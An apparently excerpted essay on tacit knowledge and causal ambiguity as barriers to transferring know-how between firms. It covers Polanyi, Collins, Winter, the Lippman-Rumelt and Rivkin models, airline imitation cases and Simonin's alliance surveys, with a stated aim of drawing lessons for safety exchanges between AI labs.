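# Tacit and ambiguous know-how as a limit on transfer between firms, and what it implies for safety exchanges between AI labs

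## What is tacit knowledge, and what does it mean to transfer it?

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but have not put into words, or cannot fully put into words. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher. Economists, sociologists and management researchers later took it up, largely because it helps explain why one firm can do something that another firm with the same equipment and textbooks cannot. The capable firm has know-how, which is the ability to do something reliably, as distinct from knowing facts about it.

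How much of a firm's know-how is tacit matters when the firm agrees to share that know-how, and also when it wants to share something else without revealing the know-how. Companies that train the most capable AI models are in the second position. They compete closely but have reasons to warn one another about dangers in their systems, and a written warning may reveal some of the know-how behind a model.

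Suppose a firm has a good process for coating lenses and gives a partner the manual, which lists every temperature and timing. Six months later the partner's lenses still come out cloudy, though nobody has cheated and engineers at both firms have read the same pages. The manual is codified knowledge, meaning knowledge recorded in text, code, drawings or formulas that a competent reader can use. Evidently, either the first firm's staff routinely do something that is not in the manual, or the partner's engineers are not yet competent enough to use it.

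### Polanyi's account

In 1949, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something. Polanyi added an explanation of why people who know how to do something often cannot say how they do it. His best-known statement of the idea is at the start of *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), which begins "from the fact that we can know more than we can tell".

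Polanyi (1962) points out in *Tacit Knowing* that a cyclist may have no idea how she keeps her balance, or quite a wrong idea, and still ride perfectly well. She must in some sense know how to make the small muscular movements involved, since she makes them, but she knows them only by relying on them while she attends to riding. Polanyi calls this subsidiary awareness, in contrast to her focal awareness of the ride as a whole. If she turned her full attention to the movements, her riding would break down.

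A child can quickly learn the formula for balancing a bicycle but will still fall off. Polanyi supplied the formula, and the philosopher Tim Thornton discusses it in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*. A rider who tips to one side by an angle α must steer into a curve on that side, with a radius proportional to v²/α, where v is the speed. If the speed doubles, the curve must be four times as wide, and if the tilt doubles, it must be half as wide.

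People do teach each other to ride bicycles. But Polanyi says that teaching works only so far as the pupil makes an intelligent effort to carry out the instructions, and that a pupil who succeeds has discovered something the teacher was not able to tell him. Every instruction leaves something for the pupil to discover, and this applies to the cloudy lenses too. The people who wrote the manual made their discoveries years ago and have probably forgotten that they had to.

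In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi argued that a craft nobody can specify in detail passes only by example, from master to apprentice, and is lost if people stop practising it for a generation. *Tacit Knowledge*, a background paper from the London School of Economics, quotes these passages and notes that Polanyi is ambiguous when he calls the rules of a skill "unspecifiable". He could mean that the performer does not need to specify them, and may perform worse if she tries, or, more strongly, that nobody ever could.

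The 1962 essay mostly supports the weak reading for single movements. Polanyi allows that motion studies can identify some of the movements in a skill, and that this can help in training. But he denies that a list of the movements adds up to the skill, since the learner must still find the knack of putting them together. He also holds that every explicit statement has a tacit part, because someone has to understand it and all understanding is tacit. That may well be true, but if all knowledge is tacit in this sense, tacitness can explain why some know-how passes easily between firms and some does not only if it comes in different kinds or degrees.

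### Unwritten, too costly to write, or impossible to write

The lens firm's manual could be missing three kinds of knowledge, all of which people call tacit. The technicians may always let the glass warm to room temperature before they load it, and nobody may have thought to mention it. They may also adjust the timings for humidity and for each supplier's glass. Writing all of that down would take a month, and it would go out of date with the next supplier. And the best operator may stop the run when the film "looks right" but be unable to say what she sees. The firm could write down the first two with enough attention, time and money, but those may not be enough for the third.

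Cowan, David and Foray (2000), in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, think economists had been far too quick to assume the operator's case. In their view, most knowledge labelled tacit could be written down, but nobody has done so because the cost exceeds the benefit. They also describe groups whose members know a codebook, meaning a shared manual or standard, so well that they no longer open or mention it. An outsider listening to them can easily conclude that they rely on knowledge that can't be put into words, when they are relying on the codebook.

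If know-how stays unwritten because of the cost of writing it down, then the amount of tacit knowledge in a firm depends on its circumstances. A manual costs roughly the same to write whether five people read it or five thousand, so a firm with a stable process and many plants will write a lot down, while a small team whose methods change every month will write little. The same know-how can go from tacit to codified when more depends on having it written down.

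The argument is good, but it is about incentives and includes no count of how much know-how falls into each group, so "most" is a judgement. Paul Duguid, a critic of the economists' approach, has also raised a difficulty with the codebook. A codebook only helps someone who can read it, and if reading it takes skill, a second codebook explaining the first will need a skilled reader too, which is Polanyi's gap again. The economists can reply, often correctly, that the gap is small for a reader in the same trade. The same document can therefore be codified knowledge to one firm and close to useless to another.

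### Collins's three kinds

The sociologist Harry Collins became interested in tacit knowledge while studying how laboratories learned to build a new kind of laser. He accepts much of the sceptics' case, but not all of it. In his 2010 book, *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, he divides tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could describe if someone made the effort. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of the book, Collins says that it is tacit "for no deep reason". The holder may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what the other person needs to be told, a case Collins calls mismatched saliences. The warming of the glass and the humidity table are both relational. A trade secret may be fully written down in the owner's safe and tacit only to the partner.

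Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like knowing how to balance on a bicycle. Collins thinks people can in principle make this knowledge explicit too, as the balancing formula shows. Humans cannot ride by following the formula, but a robot with faster reactions perhaps could.

Collective tacit knowledge is what a person knows by belonging to a group, and Collins thinks nobody will make it explicit "as far as we can foresee". In his example, machines can take over much of a master baker's work, but not the judgement of how much variation in the finished loaf is acceptable, because that standard belongs to the people who bake and eat the bread and changes as they do. In *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, a review of the book, Taber (2013) stresses how far this is from Polanyi, who saw tacit knowledge as personal. Collins locates this part of it in society, where individuals draw on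 it.

Collins says that cycling is "not quite so tacit after all" because a robot might do it by formula. Thornton objects that this confuses knowledge with the task that it is knowledge of. The objection seems right, since a robot in a laboratory does not change what a cyclist in the street knows or how she knows it. Similarly, even if some engineer could describe a firm's process completely, the partner's staff may not be able to carry it out. Whether know-how is tacit depends on whose know-how it is and when one asks, so a claim that a technique "is codified" should specify for which readers.

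Economists tend to overlook Collins's point that relational knowledge, as long as it stays unwritten, works like the other kinds. Someone who lacks it cannot tell whether it is a secret, an oversight or something inexpressible, and has to spend time with someone who has it. Collins adds that the three kinds usually occur together, which is partly why he took decades to separate them. The economists' distinction therefore makes little difference to an exchange next month, when the knowledge will be unwritten for whatever reason, but a large difference over several years if somebody has the money and the motive to get it written down.

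### Winter's scales

Neither classification helps a manager much in predicting how well a particular piece of know-how will transfer. The economist Sidney Winter had offered something more usable in his 1987 chapter "Knowledge and Competence as Strategic Assets". According to *Tacit Knowledge and Knowledge Conversion*, a later review of the field, Winter's claim that tacit knowledge gives firms a competitive advantage prompted much of the later research on knowledge in organisations.

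Winter proposed rating a knowledge asset on several scales. One runs from tacit to articulable, and along it he separates knowledge the holder can teach from knowledge the holder cannot, and knowledge someone has articulated from knowledge someone merely could. Another runs from complex to simple, where complexity means how many parts the know-how has and how strongly they depend on one another. A third is whether the know-how is observable in use, meaning that the firm reveals it just by using it. Winter also asks whether the know-how stands alone or is part of a larger system. The shape of a new chair is simple, and anyone who sees the chair can copy it. The lens coating is partly tacit and fairly complex, and a customer holding the finished lens learns little about how the firm made it.

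Later writers have altered the list. *Concepto, Tipos y Dimensiones del Conocimiento*, a Spanish article on what makes knowledge a strategic asset, lists tacit, complex, organizational, specific and systemic. Research on alliances often discusses specificity, the degree to which know-how is tied to particular equipment, people or partners.

The scales are rough. They have no unit of measurement, and two people could reasonably place the same process differently. They are mainly useful as a reminder that tacitness isn't the only thing that matters. A process that can be put fully into words may still be hard to pass on because it has four hundred interacting steps. If a process is tacit but simple, an afternoon beside the operator may be enough to learn it. None of the scales measures causal ambiguity, which is uncertainty about which actions or resources produce the result. Sometimes even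 the owner of the process is uncertain.

### Transfer and leakage

Transfer means that know-how reaches another organisation, which can then use it, with the holder's consent. Delivering the manual was not a transfer, because the partner still could not coat a lens. Leakage means that know-how reaches another organisation without the holder intending it. In both cases, what the receiver can use depends on its absorptive capacity, which is a firm's ability to recognise, understand and use outside knowledge. That ability depends on what the firm already knows. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal brought the term into general use in 1990.

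Winter saw that the features of know-how that slow leakage tend to slow deliberate transfer as well, and that a firm that makes its know-how easier to teach also makes it easier to steal. This is the best reason to expect tacit know-how to be safe from rivals. If a willing partner cannot learn a process with the manual and the owner's help by phone, a competitor without the owner's cooperation should do worse.

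Know-how that is hard to transfer to a partner is often hard for a competitor to acquire too, but not always, because the two usually have different channels available. The partner gets the channels that the contract provides, mostly documents and a few visits, which convey tacit know-how poorly. A rival that profits from a leak can use any channel that works, and may simply hire the operator who knows when the film looks right. It then has her know-how without anyone having to put it into words.

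A successful transfer also takes more know-how than a damaging leak, because the partner must be able to run the whole process, while a leaked fragment can be enough to do damage. Suppose the secret of the coating is that the firm cures it twice at a low temperature. Knowing this is nearly useless to a partner that has never coated anything, but it may be all that a rival needs if it has its own plant and has spent two years trying to get one hot cure to work. Firms often choose alliance partners that are good at something different, while rivals are by definition good at much the same thing, so the rival will often have the greater absorptive capacity for the know-how that the owner wants to protect. The rival also knows what to ask, which removes much of the problem of Collins's mismatched saliences.

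Locked doors, confidentiality agreements and patents limit leakage somewhat but do little to hinder transfer, because the owner can open the door, waive the agreement or license the patent whenever it likes. The owner cannot remove tacitness at will, even to help a friendly firm.

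## Why can a firm fail to copy what it can see?

Tacit knowledge is hard to copy because nobody has described it, but a rival can have a full description and still fail. If a competitor filmed the lens firm's coating process for a month, it would learn that the technicians warm the glass, clean the chamber on Mondays, buy from a single glassmaker and cure the film twice. It would not know which of these practices makes the lenses clear, and the lens firm may not know either. This uncertainty about which practices produce the result is called causal ambiguity.

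*Issues and Trends in Causal Ambiguity Research* (Konlechner and Ambrosini, 2019), a review of 25 years of work, describes several points where the uncertainty can arise, including the links between actions and results and between a firm's competencies and its competitive advantage. So a firm may know exactly how it gets clear lenses but not whether customers buy from it because the lenses are clear. Bernard Simonin, who studied alliances between firms, applied the concept of causal ambiguity to know-how that a partner is trying to learn and called it knowledge ambiguity.

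### The Lippman and Rumelt model

In the textbook account of competition, high profits attract new firms, whose extra output lowers the price until those profits disappear. Where profits stay high, economists usually look for a barrier to entry such as a patent, a cartel or economies of scale. In *Uncertain Imitability*, Lippman and Rumelt (1982) built a model with no such barrier, in which even firms too small to influence the price can keep earning high profits.

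In the model, a firm pays a fixed cost to enter the industry, which it cannot recover, and only then discovers its efficiency, which is a random draw. The firm knows the odds in advance, but studying the firms already in the industry does not improve them. Firms that draw badly leave. Potential entrants arrive one after another, and entry stops when what a firm can expect to earn at the current price no longer exceeds the cost of entry.

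Suppose entry costs 10, half of the entrants turn out to be efficient, and the other half earn nothing. While there are only a few efficient firms, the price is high, and each of them might earn 30 over its lifetime. A newcomer then expects to earn 15 on average, so it enters. Every efficient newcomer adds output and lowers the price. Entry stops once an efficient firm earns only 20, because a newcomer then expects to earn 10, which is what entry costs.

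If a hundred firms have entered by then, they have spent 1,000 in total, and the fifty efficient ones earn 1,000 in total. The hundred firms break even as a group, but the fifty survivors have each doubled their money. No newcomer finds it worthwhile to enter and compete that profit away, so someone who looked only at the survivors might well suspect a cartel.

In 1986 Jay Barney drew a blunter conclusion from the same reasoning, that from an economic point of view superior performance must be the result of luck. His conclusion appears in the economist Peter Zemsky's summary of the model, which Klein (2012) reproduces in *Why Do Firms Differ?* Klein adds that the paper that set out the model had little effect on the economists it was written for but became a founding work of research on business strategy.

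An efficient firm that knew why it was efficient could spend another 10 on a second plant and be sure of earning 20. It would keep building until the price fell and the extra profit disappeared. So the profits can last only if the firm doesn't understand its own success or can't expand for some other reason. Lippman and Rumelt work out one version with very small firms and another with firms of fixed size, which rules out expansion by assumption.

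The profit that lasts in this example also depends heavily on the assumption that newcomers learn nothing by watching. If studying the survivors raised a newcomer's chance of success from a half to three-quarters, firms would keep entering until an efficient firm earned 13.3, because three-quarters of 13.3 is 10, the cost of entry. A survivor's net gain would fall from 10 to 3.3. It would be 1.1 with a nine-in-ten chance and zero if copying were certain to succeed. Lippman and Rumelt assume that copying is uncertain, so their model does not explain where the uncertainty comes from or how large it is in any real industry.

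### Where the ambiguity comes from

Richard Reed and Robert DeFillippi tried to explain why a firm can fail to copy what it sees in a 1990 article in the *Academy of Management Review*. They argued that tacitness, complexity and specificity, alone or in combination, can make the causes of a firm's success unclear.

When know-how is tacit, observers can't see part of what a skilled worker does. In a coating run, for example, the manual gives a stopping time, but the best operator stops when the film looks right. Her own managers may attribute her results to the timing, and a rival who watches a video of her at work sees only someone pressing a button.

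When a process is complex, its result has too many possible explanations, even if every action is visible. Uygur (2013), in *Determinants of Causal Ambiguity and Difficulty of Knowledge Transfer within the Firm*, points out that the number of possible explanations grows with the number of parts and interactions. In a process with ten steps, any of ten single steps or 45 pairs of steps could be responsible for the result. With fifty steps there are 1,225 pairs, and some results need three or more steps together.

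With specificity, part of the cause can lie outside the process the rival is watching. The lens firm and its glassmaker may have spent ten years adjusting to each other, so that the recipe works only on that glass. A rival can then copy the recipe perfectly and still get cloudy lenses because its glass comes from a different supplier.

Each source of ambiguity calls for a different remedy. If the know-how is tacit, the rival needs to spend time beside the operator or hire her. If the process is complex and nobody in the firm knows which steps matter, hiring her will not help much, and the rival will have to run experiments. With specificity, even full understanding may not be enough, because the rival still needs the glassmaker or another supplier willing to spend years adjusting. Specificity therefore fits somewhat awkwardly in Reed and DeFillippi's list, since it can confuse an observer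 but can also block copying when there is no ambiguity.

Reed and DeFillippi expected the protection to fade as rivals learn, unless the owner keeps investing in the know-how that rivals find hard to understand.

Uygur's framework is also theoretical, and it includes two conditions that reduce ambiguity. One is the relevance of the new know-how to what the firm already knows. The other is locality, meaning that a few people hold the crux of the know-how. Locality helps the owner, who can find and question those people, but presumably it also helps a rival decide whom to hire.

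Uygur holds that complexity makes know-how hard to move because it hides the links between causes and effects. Michael Ryall's formal model in *Causal Ambiguity, Complexity, and Capability-Based Advantage* treats the two separately: complexity hinders a firm that learns by experimenting, while causal ambiguity hinders a firm that learns by watching. He also finds that ambiguity in the strategy itself is necessary but not sufficient for a lasting advantage based on capabilities. Ryall's distinction seems more useful because a rival may be able to both watch and experiment, and the know-how's owner may be well protected against only one of these.

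### Choices that depend on one another

Rivkin (2000), in *Imitation of complex strategies*, asked whether complexity alone could prevent copying. He left out the usual protections, such as scarce resources and threats of retaliation, and adapted the NK model, which the biologist Stuart Kauffman had developed to study interacting genes. A firm makes N choices, each of them yes or no. Each choice contributes something to performance, and the size of the contribution depends on that choice and on K others. Performance is the average of the contributions:

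performance = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N

The contributions are random numbers, with a separate number for every combination of the K + 1 choices involved. If K is zero, the best option for each choice doesn't depend on the firm's other choices, so the firm can find the best design by improving one choice at a time. As K rises, the best option for each choice depends increasingly on the others.

Here is a small invented example, in which the lens firm makes three choices.

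| Curing temperature | Number of cures | Film | Clear lenses per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | One | Thick | 60 |
| Hot | One | Thin | 50 |
| Hot | Two | Thick | 40 |
| Hot | Two | Thin | 45 |
| Low | One | Thick | 30 |
| Low | One | Thin | 35 |
| Low | Two | Thick | 55 |
| Low | Two | Thin | 90 |

A rival that uses one hot cure and a thick film gets 60 clear lenses. Any single change lowers that number, so a sensible engineer who tests one change at a time will keep the process as it is. Researchers call such a design a local peak, meaning that it is better than every design one change away but is not the best possible.

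The rival hears that the leader cures at a low temperature, tries this and gets 30. The best single change from there is to go back to the hot cure, and the engineers will probably conclude that the rumour was false. If the rival also copies the second cure, it gets 55, which is still worse than where it started, although one more change would bring it to 90. Csaszar and Siggelkow (2010) studied partial copying in models of this kind in *How Much to Copy?* They argue that it can be useful even when it does not reproduce the leader's performance, because it dislodges a firm from its existing practices and makes it search again. The rival at 55 has to accept a worse process for a while to benefit from this.

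With three choices, the rival could test all eight combinations. With twenty there are 1,048,576, and testing them all at one a day would take nearly 2,900 years. Rivkin notes that finding the best combination is in general an NP-complete problem, which means nobody knows a method that always finds the answer and stays quick as the number of choices grows. A rival therefore has to improve its own design step by step or copy the leader. In his model, step-by-step improvement soon gets stuck at a poor local peak, where no small change helps, and copying goes badly because small errors greatly reduce performance.

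The penalty for a copying error depends on K, the average number of other choices whose contributions each choice affects. If one choice out of twenty is wrong, it disturbs one contribution when K is 0, an average of five when K is 4, and all twenty when K is 19. A copy with that one error still gets most of the benefit when K is 0, but when K is 19 it does no better on average than a design picked at random.

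Small errors are also hard to avoid. If a rival has a 95 per cent chance of getting each choice right, and the errors are independent, its chance of getting all twenty right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. With fifty choices, the chance falls to 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. For an even chance of copying all fifty correctly, the rival would need to be right 98.6 per cent of the time on each. *What Is Strategy?* (Porter, 1996) uses the same reasoning with fewer activities, where a rival with a 90 per cent chance of matching each activity has an 81 per cent chance of matching two and a 66 per cent chance of matching four.

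This arithmetic somewhat overstates the difficulty of copying, because a rival can repair mistakes. If exactly one of twenty choices is wrong, the rival can find it in at most twenty tests by reversing each choice in turn. At 95 per cent accuracy, it has about a 74 per cent chance of making at most one error. With fifty choices that chance falls to 28 per cent, and a rival with two errors has up to 1,225 pairs to test. Errors in real firms are also unlikely to be independent. A rival will get several related choices right or wrong together, depending on whether it understands the chemistry of curing.

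The random numbers are a larger simplification, because they mean that knowing one combination gives the rival no general principle to apply to the rest. An engineer who knows some chemistry can rule out thousands of combinations without testing them, so a rival with high absorptive capacity faces a much smaller search than the model implies. Rivkin's results are best read as describing the effects of interdependence when nobody has a good theory of the process.

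*Why Copy Others?* describes a computer tournament in which strategies that relied heavily on copying did remarkably well. Entrants submitted strategies for acquiring useful behaviour in a changing environment, either by trial and error or by copying others. Copying worked well partly because other players usually performed the best behaviour they knew, so copiers saw behaviours that were already good. But each behaviour had its own payoff, and players did not have to fit several together. That is close to Rivkin's case of K equal to zero, where copying should work.

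### The owner's advantage in copying itself

Interdependence also makes it hard for a firm to copy its own operations, as when it opens a second plant. *Reproducing knowledge* (Rivkin, 2001) compares an owner that replicates its own strategy with a rival that imitates it. Both can easily copy simple strategies, but fail with highly intricate ones. If the owner has better information than the rival, its advantage is greatest when the strategy is moderately complex.

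Some simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of why copying can fail. Suppose the owner gets each choice right with probability 0.99 and the rival with probability 0.90.

| Number of choices | Owner's chance of a perfect copy | Rival's chance of a perfect copy | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% | 9 |
| 5 | 95% | 59% | 36 |
| 25 | 78% | 7% | 71 |
| 100 | 37% | under 0.1% | 37 |
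| 500 | under 1% | practically zero | under 1 |

The table varies only the number of choices, whereas Rivkin also considers how strongly they interact, but the gap between owner and imitator widens and then narrows for a similar reason. With one choice, the owner's better information hardly matters, and with five hundred, even 99 per cent accuracy on each is far too low.

Moderate complexity is therefore best for a firm that wants to grow without being copied. It's hard to say what counts as moderate in a real factory, because the answer depends on how finely one divides the process into choices, which could be as small as a machine setting or as large as a whole supplier relationship. Rivkin's proviso about information also matters. The owner can question its staff and examine the original plant while it runs, but these advantages help less if the staff don't know why the plant works.

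### Ambiguity inside the owner's firm

Uygur cites a study by Lapré and Van Wassenhove of steel wire manufacturers with several units, in which some units kept using poor routines even though others in the same company had demonstrated better ones. No contract or secrecy rule prevented copying. Ambiguity may explain the failure to copy, but so could reluctance to take instruction from a neighbouring plant.

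Researchers disagree about whether ambiguity inside the firm is good for it. *Competencies and firm performance* (King and Zeithaml, 2001) sets out both positions. On one view, an advantage lasts only if the firm's own managers understand it no better than its rivals do, because otherwise the explanation will get out. On the other, managers who do not understand a competence cannot improve it or use it elsewhere. King and Zeithaml studied 224 executives in 17 organisations and developed a model that emphasises how differently top and middle managers experience the ambiguity. For example, a plant manager may know how a coating works but not whether it wins customers, while the chief executive may know whether it wins customers but not how it works.

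Seventeen organisations is a small sample for conclusions about performance, since performance is a property of the organisation, not of each executive. Perceptions are also an imperfect measure of ambiguity, because a manager who is confident but wrong will report very little of it.

Ambrosini and Bowman (2010), in *The Impact of Causal Ambiguity on Competitive Advantage and Rent Appropriation*, name the two managers' problems. Linkage ambiguity is uncertainty about how a resource leads to advantage, while characteristic ambiguity comes from features of the resource itself, such as tacitness. They distinguish firms whose managers perceive only one kind from those whose managers perceive both. A firm with characteristic ambiguity alone is probably best placed, because it knows what to protect and invest in, and its rivals still have trouble reproducing it.

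Winter pointed out that teachable know-how is also easier to steal. This is a particular problem for a firm that wants to grow, since it must spread its know-how to new people and sites. Russell Coff, David Coff and Roger Eastvold (2006) called this the knowledge-leveraging paradox. The lens firm can stay small and obscure, or it can write a good manual for ten new plants and accept that some copies will leak.

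A firm may be able to soften the choice by dividing the process into modules that depend little on one another, so that a team can improve one without upsetting the rest. Ethiraj, Levinthal and Roy simulated this in *The Dual Role of Modularity* (2008) and found a significant trade-off, in that the designs that best help a firm innovate are not the ones that best preserve its lead over imitators. This fits the copying arithmetic, since a rival can also copy one module without upsetting the rest.

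McEvily, Das and McCabe (2000) argue that ambiguity protects a competence from imitation but may make the firm more vulnerable to substitution by a rival that meets the same need in a different way. If the lens firm does not know why customers like its coating, it will be slow to notice a plastic that needs no coating. McEvily and colleagues think firms should identify the causes of their success, even at some risk of imitation, because a firm that understands those causes can make more credible commitments to the people it depends on.

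Managers who cannot tell what drives their firm's results may have to experiment with the business itself. In *Strategy Making Under Causal Ambiguity*, Elaine Mosakowski treated diversification as such an experiment, in which a firm enters new activities to learn where its resources are worth most. Her data on computer firms were generally consistent with this view, though firms also diversify for many other reasons.

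A firm that does not understand its own process also can't judge well what to keep secret. The lens firm may guard the exact temperature, which matters very little, and let visitors see the double cure. If it treats everything as secret, it will withhold a good deal that would have been harmless to share.

### Copying without understanding

Southwest Airlines is a good test of these ideas because any passenger could see so much of what it did. In the early 1990s it flew short routes with frequent departures, low fares, no meals and quick turnarounds at the gate. Continental Airlines launched Continental Lite to compete with it, dropping meals and first class, cutting fares, adding departures and shortening gate time. But Continental remained a full-service airline on its other routes, and it kept its mixed fleet, seat assignments, baggage transfers and use of travel agents. Porter reports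 that matching a few of Southwest's activities without the whole interlocking system had disastrous results. For example, quick turnarounds were hard to achieve when planes had to wait for transferred bags.

Continental had copied a subset of a top performer's practices, a strategy that *A contingency perspective on imitation strategies* (Posen and colleagues, 2020) calls copying the best. The outcome fits Rivkin's model well, since several correct choices combined with a few incompatible ones produced something worse than either airline's usual service.

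Continental's failure to copy Southwest is much weaker evidence for causal ambiguity. Porter's explanation is that Continental tried to do two incompatible things at once. Its managers could see that Southwest did not assign seats, and they may have understood why, but they kept assigning seats because their existing customers expected it. Dierickx and Cool's *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage* lists causal ambiguity as one of five obstacles to imitation. Another is that a firm that tries to build in one year what took a competitor ten usually gets less for its money, which may also have hurt Continental.

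Ryanair had much less to protect than Continental. It was a small, loss-making Irish airline when its managers studied Southwest and rebuilt the company on a similar model in the early 1990s, and it did very well. So another airline could copy Southwest if it was willing to copy most of the system. Ryanair's managers may have understood the system better than Continental's did, or they may have been freer to act on what they understood.

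Aspirin is a harder case for the theory because other firms copied it when even Bayer knew almost nothing about how it worked. Bayer began selling it in 1899, and many other firms were making it long before the pharmacologist John Vane explained in 1971 how it reduces pain and inflammation. They could copy it because a chemist who makes the same molecule gets the same effect without needing to know why. Causal ambiguity protects a firm when imitators cannot reproduce everything and have to guess which parts to keep.

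Whether a firm can copy a product by examining it depends on how much of what matters is in the product itself. Examining a coated lens reveals little about how to coat another, while a tablet contains everything the patient needs. Distillation, which worries some AI developers, is an intermediate case. It means training one model on another's outputs so that it gains some of the other's abilities. Even when copying works, the copier may get a good product without the know-how to develop the next one. For example, the other firms that made aspirin did not learn from the molecule how Bayer's chemists had chosen it.

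## What did Simonin measure in alliances, and what did he find?

Continental and Ryanair are only two cases, and neither shows which feature of Southwest's know-how made it hard to copy. Simonin, of Tufts University, tried to separate such features by asking many multinationals the same questions about what they had learned from an alliance partner. These firms had an easier task than Continental, because the other side had agreed to work with them.

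Simonin's main results are in three papers. *Ambiguity and the process of knowledge transfer in strategic alliances* (1999) covered technological know-how, using answers from 147 multinationals. *Transfer of Marketing Know-How in International Strategic Alliances* (1999) covered marketing know-how, using answers from 151. *An empirical investigation of the process of knowledge transfer* (2004) returned to technological know-how, again with 147 multinationals, and also covered how much the firm wanted to learn and how well equipped it was to do so.

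Both papers on technological know-how give the figure 147, which suggests that they analyse one survey. The figure of 151 also recurs, as the number of firms surveyed for Simonin (1997), *The importance of collaborative know-how*. Equal totals aren't proof, but separate surveys would be unlikely to match twice. It is probably safest to treat the 2004 paper as a second analysis of the 1999 answers, in which case its finding that ambiguity matters adds little independent support to the earlier one.

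### The questions

Simonin starts with seven conditions that might make a partner's know-how ambiguous. Three of them, tacitness, specificity and complexity, come from Reed and DeFillippi. The other four are the learner's prior experience with that kind of know-how, partner protectiveness (how hard the partner tries to keep its know-how from the learner), cultural distance between the firms' countries, and organisational distance (differences in how the two companies work).

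*Peranan Ambiguity dalam Proses Alih Pengetahuan Melalui Aliansi Stratejik* (Alamsyah, Supratikno and Wijanto, 2006) was a replication in Indonesia of Simonin's study of technological know-how, with a questionnaire based on the original. Executives answered 18 questions about the partner's know-how and the alliance, on a scale from 1 to 6. The researchers then dropped two questions that measured their intended ideas poorly. The other 16 give little information on each idea.

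| Idea | Questions left | What they concern |
|---|---|---|
| Tacitness | 2 | Whether the know-how is codifiable and explicit |
| Specificity | 2 | Equipment and resources |
| Complexity | 1 | Techniques |
| Prior experience | 2 | Expertise and experience |
| Protectiveness | 2 | Restricting and protecting know-how |
| Cultural distance | 1 | Differences in culture |
| Organisational distance | 2 | Differences between the companies |
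| Ambiguity | 1 | How clear the know-how is |
| Transfer | 3 | Learning, reliance on the partner, assimilation |

The Indonesian study therefore measures ambiguity by one executive's answer to one question, although the whole theory depends on ambiguity. Like King and Zeithaml's data, that answer records only what a manager perceives. This is tolerable if ambiguity is itself a perception, and Ho, Ghauri and Kafouros define it that way in *Knowledge Acquisition in International Strategic Alliances*, as the perceived difficulty of understanding what a partner's knowledge does and how to use it. A manager's perception is harder to accept as a measure of transfer, because whether the lens firm's partner can now coat a lens is a matter of fact, and an executive two levels above the coating room may not know.

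Self-reports can also make two things look related when they are not. Suppose ambiguity has no effect on transfer, but a third of the variation in each answer comes from how pleased the executive is with the alliance. Pleased executives will say that the partner's know-how is clear and that they have learned a lot, while disappointed ones will say the opposite. The two answers will then correlate at about −0.33, which would look like good evidence that ambiguity hinders transfer. Simonin presumably knew of this problem, since his 2004 paper cites Podsakoff and Organ's 1986 article on the problems of self-reports.

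Only the learning firms answered the questionnaire. They judged how tacit their partner's know-how was and how closely the partner guarded it, though the partner knew more about both. A firm that learned little has a motive to say that its partner was secretive. After six months of cloudy lenses, the lens firm's partner might well have called the lens firm protective, while the lens firm would have pointed to the manual as evidence that it had shared its know-how.

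The questions on transfer also don't cover whether the partner consented. A firm that learned a process by watching its partner more closely than the partner wanted would still report that it had learned a lot, so Simonin's measure of "transfer" probably includes some leakage.

### How the model works

Simonin could not observe tacitness or ambiguity directly, only people's answers about them. He used a structural equation model, a statistical method for estimating relationships between quantities that a researcher can measure only indirectly. It has two parts, which a computer program estimates together. The first links each answer to the hidden quantity behind it:

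answer = loading × hidden quantity + error

The loading measures how closely the answer follows the hidden quantity. If two questions about tacitness both have high loadings, the program treats what their answers share as tacitness and the rest as error. A single question allows no such comparison, so the Indonesian model treats its one answer on ambiguity as a perfect measure of ambiguity. The method removes random error, but not the effect of an executive's general satisfaction with the alliance, which shifts all the answers in the same direction.

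The second part links the hidden quantities to one another. Simonin's 1999 model comes down to two equations:

ambiguity = a₁ × tacitness + a₂ × specificity + a₃ × complexity + a₄ × prior experience + a₅ × protectiveness + a₆ × cultural distance + a₇ × organisational distance + error

transfer = b × ambiguity + error

The theory predicts that six of the a's are positive and that the seventh, a₄, is negative, because an experienced learner should be less puzzled. It also predicts that b is negative. The program searches for the values that best reproduce the correlations among the answers.

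None of the seven conditions appears in the second equation, so they can affect transfer only by making the know-how more or less ambiguous. This makes ambiguity a full mediator, meaning that it accounts for the whole effect. If tacitness and ambiguity had a correlation of 0.6, and ambiguity and transfer a correlation of −0.5, full mediation would imply a correlation of 0.6 × −0.5, or −0.30, between tacitness and transfer. If the actual correlation were −0.45, ambiguity would account for only part of the effect, and the second equation would need a term for tacitness, with a coefficient of about −0.23.

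Full mediation is a strong claim, since it implies that tacitness hinders transfer only by leaving the partner unsure what produces the result. But a violin pupil may know that her teacher's bowing makes the sound and still be unable to copy it. For skills like this, one would expect tacitness to hinder transfer directly, even when the cause is clear.

The model also can't be used to tell which way the effects run, because Simonin surveyed the firms only once. In the example above, the arrows could go the other way, from transfer to ambiguity to tacitness, and the predicted correlation between transfer and tacitness would still be −0.30. A firm that has learned a process well will find it clear, and may then call it easy to write down. This is a serious problem for tacitness and ambiguity, which people judge partly by how the learning went, but not for a condition like the partner's nationality,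 which learning its technology doesn't change. To settle the direction, a researcher would have to survey the same firms before the alliance began and again some years later.

### Technological and marketing know-how

In his study of technological know-how, Simonin found that ambiguity fully mediated the effects of tacitness, prior experience, complexity, cultural distance and organisational distance on transfer, whereas he said earlier research had generally assumed that such conditions affect transfer directly. On his account, cultural distance between partners hinders transfer because it makes the know-how harder to interpret.

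The five do not include specificity or partner protectiveness. Alamsyah and colleagues report that specificity was not significant in Simonin's study, meaning that its effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This is not very surprising, because specificity can block copying without any ambiguity, as with the lens firm's glass, and a measure of ambiguity would not capture that.

The absence of protectiveness from the sources of ambiguity is odder, because a partner that hides part of its process should leave the other side confused. One possible reason is that a learner who knows exactly what the partner is withholding is obstructed without being confused. Another comes from Collins's observation that someone who lacks a piece of knowledge often can't tell whether it was withheld deliberately or left out by mistake. If a partner hides things well, an executive may therefore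 report a good deal of ambiguity but little protectiveness.

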